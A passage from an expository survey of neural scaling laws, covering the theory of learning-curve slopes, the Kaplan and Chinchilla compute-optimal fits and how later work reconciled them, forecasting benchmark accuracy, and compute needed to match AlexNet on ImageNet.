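Multiplying the data by $m$ then has nearly the same proportional effect at every large $n$, so $f(n) = n^{-b}\,\ell(n)$, where $\ell$ is slowly varying, meaning that $\ell(mn)/\ell(n)$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The logarithm is the standard example. Multiplying $n$ by 100 raises $\log n$ by a third if $n$ is a million, but only by a sixth if $n$ is a trillion.

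In 1967, long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks, Samuel Karlin studied balls thrown at random into an infinite row of boxes with unequal probabilities. If the boxes are situations and the balls are training examples, the learner's error is the total probability of the boxes that are still empty. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects and extends Karlin's results. For slopes strictly between 0 and 1, it shows that frequencies equal to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$ times a slowly varying factor lead to an error of $n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$ times another slowly varying factor, and that the converse holds. The converse justifies working back from a slope to frequencies, as in the table above, as long as the learner does nothing but remember.

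Two of their other results help check the model. The unseen probability for a single random sequence of examples converges to its average, so one large training set should give almost the same point on the curve as the average over many. Among the situations seen in training, the share seen exactly once tends to $1 - b$. More than half of the distinct words in Hutter's book sample appear only once, which would suggest a slope below 0.5 for that text.

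Some frequencies don't produce a regularly varying curve. If each situation's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous one's, the error multiplied by $n$ oscillates without converging.

A slowly varying factor can distort a fitted slope even when the sample is very large. Consider the curve $n^{-1/2}\log n$, with limiting slope 0.5. Its local slope, the steepness at a given point on logarithmic axes, is

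$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

This is 0.43 at a million examples and 0.46 at a trillion. A straight line through the points at 10,000 and a million examples has a slope of 0.41. At 100,000 examples the true curve is only 2% above that line, which is easy to mistake for noise. Extended to a trillion examples, the line overestimates the error by about 70%.

The problem is worse for shallow curves. The function $1/\ln n$ has a limiting slope of zero, but its local slope is 0.072 at a million examples, about what the Baidu team measured for language, and still 0.036 at a trillion. So a measured slope of 0.07 over a limited range does not show that the limiting slope is above zero.

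Training methods can also introduce logarithms, whatever the frequencies of situations. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) analysed linear regression with noisy answers in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. With the best constant learning rate for the length of the run, the excess risk is proportional to $(\log n)/n$ after one pass through $n$ examples, and to $1/n$ after many passes over the same examples. Letting the learning rate decay removes the logarithm even with a single pass.

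### Classical rates and universal rates

The older predictions of 1/2 and 1 come from problems with a fixed number of unknowns. A learner that estimates one number from $n$ noisy examples typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The slope is 1/2 if the loss is proportional to the size of this error, and 1 if the loss grows as its square, as it does near the minimum of most smooth loss functions. Hutter conjectures that explaining other slopes requires data of unbounded complexity, which no finite set of parameters can fully capture.

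Bounds on classification error give the same two exponents through a different derivation. Novikov reviews bounds that hold for every data source at once, provided the class of rules has limited flexibility. The excess risk falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ in general, and about as fast as $1/n$ if some rule in the class makes no mistakes.

Shallower slopes appear when the learner has to estimate a whole function. Suppose the function has $s$ derivatives and $d$ inputs, and the learner divides the input space into cells of width $h$ and fits a simple formula in each. The squared error from the formula's crudeness is about $h^{2s}$. Each cell contains about $nh^d$ examples, so noise adds about $1/(nh^d)$. Making these two equal gives the best width:

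$$h^{2s} = \frac{1}{n h^{d}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad h = n^{-1/(2s+d)} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{error} \approx n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

With two derivatives, the slope is 0.8 for one input, 0.29 for ten and 0.07 for about 53. This theory can therefore also match the Baidu language slope by assuming that text has about 53 effective dimensions, instead of assuming a heavy tail of rare situations.

All these rates describe the worst source that the assumptions allow. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a bound traces only the upper envelope of the learning curves, and every individual curve may fall faster. The counting model is an extreme example, because for any number of training examples there is an environment with 100 times as many equally likely situations, where the learner still fails 99% of the time. The envelope over all such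 environments therefore never falls, although the curve for each environment falls exponentially.

Bousquet and colleagues instead ask how fast the error falls for each source separately, with constants that may depend on the source. They prove that the rate can only be exponential, linear (proportional to $1/n$) or arbitrarily slow. The rate is exponential for a finite list of situations. It is linear for finding a cut-off point on a line, because the learner can make errors only in the gap between the nearest examples on either side, and that gap shrinks as $1/n$. It can be arbitrarily slow for an infinite list of unrelated situations, because there are always possible frequencies with a heavier tail.

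A slope of 0.07 or 0.35 comes from one particular source in a problem where slower sources also exist, so it is not a fourth kind of rate. Predicting the slope requires an assumption about the source, such as that it follows a Zipf distribution. This classification assumes that some rule in the class gets arbitrarily close to zero error. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the approach to problems where no rule does.

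### Skills instead of situations

A neural network doesn't keep a separate record for every sentence. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that it learns discrete skills, or "quanta", each useful in many situations. In this model, the network learns the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law. The mathematics is the same as in the counting model, with skills in place of situations. The model also explains how a capability can appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, since the network learns each skill abruptly but each has only a small effect on the average loss.

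Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For large language models, they used the models' gradients (the directions in which each prediction would push the parameters) to sort predictions into skills automatically. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law, with an exponent that fitted the measured scaling of the loss. They call this finding tentative, but their work is the most direct attempt to measure the frequencies instead of inferring them from the curve.

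Unlike the plain counting model, the quantization model makes a testable prediction about how the slope against model size relates to the slope against training time. If a network has room for $N$ skills and learns the most common ones, the remaining error is about $N^{-\beta}$, so the slope for size is $\beta$. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the slope for time is $\beta/(1+\beta)$. A slope of 0.30 for size would then imply 0.23 for time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the slope for size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model in which the two slopes are equal, which it describes as closer to published results. Both models predict a slope of zero when frequencies are exactly inversely proportional to rank, which clearly disagrees with observation.

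Rare skills may also matter more, or less, than their frequency suggests. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give each feature of the data a frequency proportional to $k^{-\zeta}$ and a separate weight in the loss proportional to $k^{-\omega}$ (they use a different letter). The same derivation leads to a slope of

$$b = \frac{\omega - 1}{\zeta}$$

In the original counting model, frequency and weight have the same exponent. If frequency falls as $k^{-2}$ but weight falls only as $k^{-1.5}$, the slope drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

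None of this explains why skills should follow a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law by assuming instead that a network has to cross barriers between one way of computing and the next. If barrier heights follow an exponential distribution and the waiting time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

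### The spectrum of the data

Another family of explanations doesn't assume discrete units. These explanations usually study kernel regression, which predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases. The variation in the data can be split into independent directions and ranked by variance, and the list of variances is called the spectrum. A learner can learn the high-variance directions from a few examples, but it needs many examples to reliably distinguish the low-variance ones from noise.

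Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive the slope for a spectrum that falls as a power law. Let the variance of direction $i$ be $i^{-q}$, and let the learner ignore directions with variance below a threshold $\lambda$. It then fits about $\lambda^{-1/q}$ directions, and each adds noise proportional to $1/n$. The directions it ignores cost about $\lambda^{2r}$, where $r$ measures how strongly the true function concentrates in the leading directions. The total is

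$$\lambda^{2r} + \frac{\lambda^{-1/q}}{n}$$

which is smallest when $\lambda$ is about $n^{-1/(2r+1/q)}$. The slope is therefore

$$b = \frac{2r}{2r + 1/q}$$

The paper states its assumption with $1/q$ as the exponent of the spectrum, but its calculation requires $q$. If $r$ is 1/2, the slope is 0.60 for a spectrum with $q = 1.5$ and 0.75 for one with $q = 3$. The classical formula for smooth functions is a special case, because more input dimensions make the spectrum flatter.

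Bi and Calhoun call a flat spectrum redundant. For transformers, they assume that the spectrum has a power-law tail and that the tail stays stable as the network learns. They therefore go too far in presenting their result as a rigorous explanation of scaling laws in general, transformers included. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) objects that kernel methods only approximate deep learning and are too limited to explain the success of modern language and vision models. It combines Zipf-distributed features with data built in layers, the way phrases are built from words.

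### Is the slope a property of the data or of the learner?

Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. The Baidu measurements give this some support, since the slopes varied much more with the task than with the architecture. If this were true in general, better methods would only shift a curve sideways, and a method's compute-equivalent gain would be the same at every scale.

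The counting model can't establish this, because its only learner always remembers a situation after one example, so only the environment can affect the curve's shape. Novikov's paper includes a counterexample in which all situations are equally likely, but the chance of mastering a new one falls as the learner improves. If that chance is proportional to the square of the remaining error, the error falls as a power law with slope 1/2, whereas the basic learner's error falls exponentially in the same environment.

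Yan, Wen and colleagues found that repeating the data can change the slope. In one of their models, the frequency of features falls as $k^{-3.5}$ and their weight in the loss as $k^{-4.5}$. With few passes through the data, the slope against dataset size is 0.78. With enough passes it is 1, the value Zhao and Ren's formula gives for a learner that remembers everything it has seen. A single pass does worse because some features have such small values in the input that one exposure hardly changes the parameters. The number of passes needed grows with the dataset, and simulations closely matched the predicted rate of growth.

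Kernel regression has similar cases. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, review two standard algorithms, kernel ridge regression and gradient flow, that both achieve the best possible rate when the true function is moderately smooth. When the function is very smooth, kernel ridge regression stops benefiting from the extra smoothness, but gradient flow can still reach the best rate. On real text, Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper slope for transformers than for an older architecture, a difference that the data alone doesn't explain.

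Bi and Calhoun's theory suggests one way this could happen. In it, the slope depends on the data as the learner represents them. Recoding the data reversibly leaves the slope unchanged, but a network that learns a less redundant representation has a steeper curve. The learner partly creates the representation, so the line between learner and environment isn't very clear.

Novikov also argues that researchers can't infer a learner's internal structure from its curve, because different mechanisms produce power laws that look the same. For example, if a population of learners has exponential curves and varied speeds, its average curve is a power law. This argument is sound, but it also undermines the claim about environments. If varied learners, rare situations and a long spectrum can all produce the same line, researchers can't identify the environment from it either. They can still use slopes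 in controlled comparisons, where they change the data and keep the method the same, or the reverse.

Developers also choose part of the environment. Suppose situations come up in use with frequency $k^{-2}$, but the developer selects training examples so that their frequency falls only as $k^{-1.5}$. By Zhao and Ren's formula, the slope rises from 0.50 to 0.67, with the same learner and the same test. Novikov works out the best selection for four situations that come up in use 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time:

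| Training examples | Success, training matches use | Success, equal shares | Success, best shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The best allocation of five examples leaves out the rarest situation, while the best allocation of 20 is fairly close to equal across situations. A gain from better-chosen data can therefore grow with scale and look like a gain from a better algorithm.

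### What a pure memoriser cannot do

The counting model's biggest omission is generalization. In the model, a learner learns nothing about one situation from seeing another. By contrast, Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall sharply at about 415 examples. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a learner that only memorized examples would still fail on more than 99.999% of them at that point, and would need tens of millions of examples to do well.

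Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the observed power laws. One defense is to group similar inputs into cells and assume that one example teaches the learner the whole cell. If the cells are fixed in advance, the counting formula still applies, with cell frequencies replacing the frequencies of single inputs. Hutter thinks it more plausible that the grouping changes as data accumulate, which would affect the slope. The quantization model has the same difficulty, since it takes the list of skills as given and doesn't explain how a network discovers that two problems require the same skill.

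The basic model also leaves out forgetting, so its expected error can never rise with more data, and it cannot produce the peaks and dips that some real curves show. Novikov adds forgetting in another variant. Each time a situation comes up, the learner masters it with probability $w$ if it does not know it, or forgets it with probability $u$ if it does. Success then levels off at $w/(w+u)$. If $w$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.1, the learner eventually fails 10% of the time, even though every situation has a definite answer. On a graph this looks exactly like irreducible loss, but a learner that forgot less would have a lower floor.

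## Loss against compute: the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

A developer planning a large language model usually has a fixed amount of compute, and can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so at fixed compute, doubling $N$ means halving $D$. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 measured how the loss depends on this choice. They gave conflicting advice, and the slopes of their compute curves differed by a factor of about three.

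### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings (the table that gives the model a list of numbers for each token). They trained on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, though some runs used as few as 22 million of those tokens. A typical run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each.

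Kaplan et al. fitted a power law to the loss for each resource, using runs in which the other resources didn't limit performance. None of these formulas includes a term for irreducible loss.

| Limiting resource | Exponent | Fall in loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4% |

The compute exponent includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens per step. Without this correction, the exponent is 0.057. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

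The best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times the compute called for a model about 5.4 times larger trained on 1.9 times as much text. With compute fixed, this split favors model size because larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents for loss, which falls faster with data than with parameters, but those exponents assume an unlimited supply of the other resource. The way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop while the loss was still about 10% above where it would settle. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this takes 65% less compute than training a smaller model until it is within 2%. OpenAI's GPT-3, whose size was partly influenced by this advice, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion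 tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues also explained why their laws must eventually fail. If the number of tokens grows only as $C^{0.27}$, the data law allows the loss to fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, but the compute law predicts that it falls as $C^{-0.05}$. The two curves cross at roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that this loss might be the irreducible loss of the text.

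### Chinchilla's three estimates

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

In one method, the team trained each model size four times, for different lengths, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is compute.

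They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At a given budget, a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the final loss plotted against model size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, and this time the best size grew as $C^{0.49}$. Lastly, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave $C^{0.46}$.

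All three results imply that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, roughly threefold each for ten times the compute. To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

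This wasn't a clean comparison, because the team had also changed the optimiser and made small changes to the tokenizer and the mix of data. But they also ran a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP with the same training settings for both models. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's. The new allocation is also algorithmic progress, since it reaches a given loss with less compute.

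### From the formula to the compute curve

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" derives the loss formula $L(N, D) = E + A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$ from a decomposition of the expected risk. $E$ is the Bayes risk, the second term is the approximation error of a model with $N$ parameters, and the third is the error that remains because training made a single pass through $D$ tokens.

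The compute curve follows from minimising this loss on a fixed budget. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ gives

$$L = E + A N^{-a} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{b}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero and multiplying by $N$ gives the condition for the best allocation:

$$a A N^{-a} = b B D^{-b}$$

In words, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss by the same amount. If they didn't, the developer could do better by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

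$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{b/(a+b)}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a/(a+b)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{1/(a+b)}$$

The two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion, so their sum is a power law in compute:

$$L - E = \left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right) A N^{-a} \;\propto\; C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

The slope $ab/(a+b)$ is smaller than either $a$ or $b$, because the compute has to go toward both a larger model and more text. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the slope is half their shared value.

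The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped too early. The original paper also rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The published confidence interval for the growth of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was a sign of trouble, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

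The table compares the original, unrounded constants with the corrected ones. The lower rows apply the derivation above to Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| $a$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $b$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Slope of the compute curve | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88× | 49× |
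| Best model for Chinchilla's budget | 41 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| Reducible loss | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The corrected formula gives an optimal model almost exactly like the one DeepMind trained. The original formula gives a much smaller model, with about 70 tokens per parameter according to Besiroglu and colleagues, which is odd because it was fitted to the same experiments. The corrected constants are still uncertain, with standard errors of 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for $E$.

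A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a bigger improvement. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.053, and the original predicts 0.067 because it has a lower floor and so more reducible loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

In the formula, the best model size grows as $C^{b/(a+b)}$, so the term that falls more slowly gets the larger share of any new compute. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a similar formula to their training curves, with exponents of 0.077 for parameters and 0.76 for training steps. With those exponents, the best size grows as about $C^{0.91}$, close to the 0.88 they measured before correcting for batch size. In their runs, longer training appeared to lower the loss quickly and then stop helping.

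Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. After 10 billion tokens on that schedule, the learning rate is still near its maximum, so the loss is higher than at the end of a run planned for 10 billion tokens.

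Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They closely copied Kaplan's set-up on two datasets, then changed one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
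|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, settings tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of their compute counts, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embeddings. It accounts for about 10% of total compute in a large model and about 90% in the smallest ones.

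The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For the small models, this was longer than an entire efficient training run. They had to process extra text to finish it, which made the best model size look too small at low compute budgets and made it seem to grow too fast with compute. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

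The last row mainly reflects batch size. With half a million tokens per step, a small model trained on an efficient budget takes only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. This row reproduces the Chinchilla result without lowering the learning rate at all, so the learning rate schedule can't be the main cause.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. From the sizes of DeepMind's models, they estimated that a model with $n$ parameters outside the embeddings has about $n + 47{,}491\,n^{1/3}$ in total. By this estimate, embeddings make up 83% of the total when $n$ is one million, half at 10 million and 5% at one billion. Embeddings grow more slowly than the rest of the model, so if the best total size grows as the square root of compute, the part outside the embeddings has to grow faster.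 Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 models in Kaplan's size range and left out the embeddings. The best size grew as $C^{0.78}$ with the corrected constants and $C^{0.74}$ with the original ones, compared with Kaplan's $C^{0.73}$.

They checked this on five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were not. These models are tiny, but Porian's runs used about a thousand times more compute and support the same explanation. All of these problems fade in larger models, where the output layer is a small part of the total and a fixed warm-up is a small part of the run.

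### How the experiment affects the slope

The same choices affect the slope of the compute curve, as does the decision to include an irreducible loss.

| Source | Compute counted | Irreducible loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, corrected for batch size | without embeddings | none | 0.050 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, fixed batch size | without embeddings | none | 0.057 |
| Pearce and Song, simulating Kaplan's method | without embeddings | none | 0.066 to 0.069 |
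| Porian and colleagues, tuned runs | with output layer | fitted | about 0.10 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | all | 1.69 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | all | 1.82 | 0.178 |

The simulated row comes from the same Chinchilla formula as the last two rows. Counting compute differently, looking only at small models and leaving out the floor are enough to reduce the slope by more than half.

Kaplan's points also lay on a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, which seemed to justify a formula with no floor. Pearce and Song found that the Chinchilla formula also looks nearly straight over the range of Kaplan's points when the embeddings are left out. Porian's team found that the long warm-up and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving out the output layer made their compute too low, and that these two errors almost cancelled. A good fit to a straight line is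 therefore weak evidence that the slope is right.

Runs that agree on the best allocation can still differ in slope. Porian's tuned runs match the Chinchilla allocation almost exactly, but their slope is only about 0.10. The constant learning rate may be part of the reason. In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate during the run helped more as compute increased, which would make the curve steeper.

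These differences affect estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new method lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized run by 0.02, about 1%. The compute-equivalent gain is 2.2 by the corrected formula, 1.8 by the original formula, and 1.2 by Kaplan's power law with an exponent of 0.050.

### Does the formula hold further out?

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the lower edge of their training curves was slightly bent on logarithmic axes. Straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of the points gave different forecasts, and the bend suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they had predicted. Later work has mostly supported their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds under deliberate changes to the analysis.

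The Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately away from the best allocation of compute between model size and data. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, which assumes that the benefit of more text doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions are poor when text is very scarce or very plentiful for the size of the model, and that linking the two terms, as one of Kaplan's formulas did, reduced the errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

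Developers often depart from the best allocation on purpose. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so they train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small departure adds only modestly to training compute. By the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size needs about 18% more compute to reach the same loss. A compute curve drawn through released models will partly reflect these decisions.

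Extrapolation has a mixed record. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the losses of five larger models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. But even a 1% error in loss is equivalent to a factor of about two in compute for a language model of Chinchilla's size. *Small-Scale Experiments* is more pessimistic about forecasting large models from small ones, citing the discrepancies between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results.

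An error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the curve is extrapolated, as Zhao and Ren show for a simulated forecast. If the slope is off by 0.02, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 10% at a hundred times the compute and 20% at ten thousand times. More data points would help, and *Universal scaling law* (2026) suggests taking them from partway through the same training runs. If every model has the same planned number of tokens per parameter, the losses at any given fraction of the run, say halfway, follow a power law with the same exponent as the final losses, so researchers can include them in the fit.

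The slope can also change with the architecture. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a transformer that gains parameters during training and has a steeper compute curve than the ordinary version. The paper's fitted law correctly predicted the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest compute budget used in the fit. The compute-equivalent gain rises from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP to 1.8 at that model's budget, so the innovation is scale-dependent. The paper also gives a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, but this figure extrapolates to about 8,000 times the largest budget tested and assumes that both architectures have the same irreducible loss.

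### Running out of fresh text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model sees each token once. Equal scaling uses up text quickly, and Yan, Wen and colleagues cite a projection that developers could exhaust the public supply as early as 2028. The alternative is to go through the same text several times. An earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues gives the amount of fresh text that $K$ passes are worth, as a multiple of the dataset:

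$$1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R}\right), \qquad R \approx 15.4$$

Four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much and forty passes to 15.2 times, with a limit of 16.4 times. Compute rises in proportion to the number of passes, so the curve of loss against compute flattens.

In this formula, the value of a repeat doesn't depend on how much text there is. Yan, Wen and colleagues tested this by training a model of 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. For the first four or five passes, old text was nearly as good as new. After roughly four to six passes, $K$ passes over a dataset were worth only as much as new text $0.75K$ times its size, and larger datasets took more passes to reach that point. This dependence on dataset size contradicts the formula, but the result comes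 from one small model and only a tenfold range of dataset sizes, so it is weak evidence of how often a developer could repeat trillions of tokens.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to fit a scaling law that accounts for repeated data. It then used the law to predict the losses of models up to 20 times larger, trained for up to 64 passes over their data, and reported that the law transferred cleanly.

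### From loss to benchmark accuracy

Few people care about the loss for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on books, Wikipedia and other text fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, but they warned that smooth improvements in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in accuracy. On one collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of about 4% in loss, but their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 percentage points.

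The usual way to forecast accuracy has two stages: predict the loss from compute, then the accuracy from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss. They trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on twelve benchmarks and fitted

$$-\ln Q = K\,C^{-s}$$

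where $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. $K$ and $s$ are constants for each benchmark. The curve is S-shaped. If $-\ln Q$ starts at 3 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy goes from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. Someone who saw only the first few points might think that a new ability had appeared, although the underlying power law never changes. Novikov makes a related point about human learning, where marking each answer as simply right or wrong can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one.

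Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. In a separate comparison, the direct method was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-stage methods by more than 4. Loss correlated strongly with accuracy, but errors in the first stage of the two-stage methods carried over into the second. The team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy, so the direct method can't forecast a skill that small models lack completely.

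How well the loss predicts accuracy also depends on the training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models trained on repeated or paraphrased text all fell on one curve of benchmark performance against loss, though it had recast the benchmarks as text prediction, which makes them more similar to the loss. Krajewski and colleagues made a larger change to the training text, replacing a mixture that included code and mathematics with ordinary web pages. On budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the models trained on web pages still improved predictably on general knowledge but did no better than chance in code and mathematics.

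## Image classifiers: the compute needed to match AlexNet

Measuring progress over the years requires comparing many methods at one level of performance, whereas the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves each describe one method at many scales. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared image classifiers at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The copy that Hernandez and Brown trained put the right class among its five best guesses for 79.1% of new images. They then trained newer networks from scratch and recorded how much compute each used to match that score.

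### Seven years of records

AlexNet needs about 0.77 billion FLOP to classify an image and three times as much to train on it, the same ratio as for language models. Training on 1.28 million images for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) therefore takes 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 open-source models, including AlexNet, and got figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet, from its designers. Six of the 16 held the record for the lowest compute needed to match AlexNet at some point. The dates come from OpenAI's list of record holders.

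| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP to classify an image | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25× |
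| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer epochs to match it, so its total compute was lower. Most of ShuffleNet's saving came from using less compute per image.

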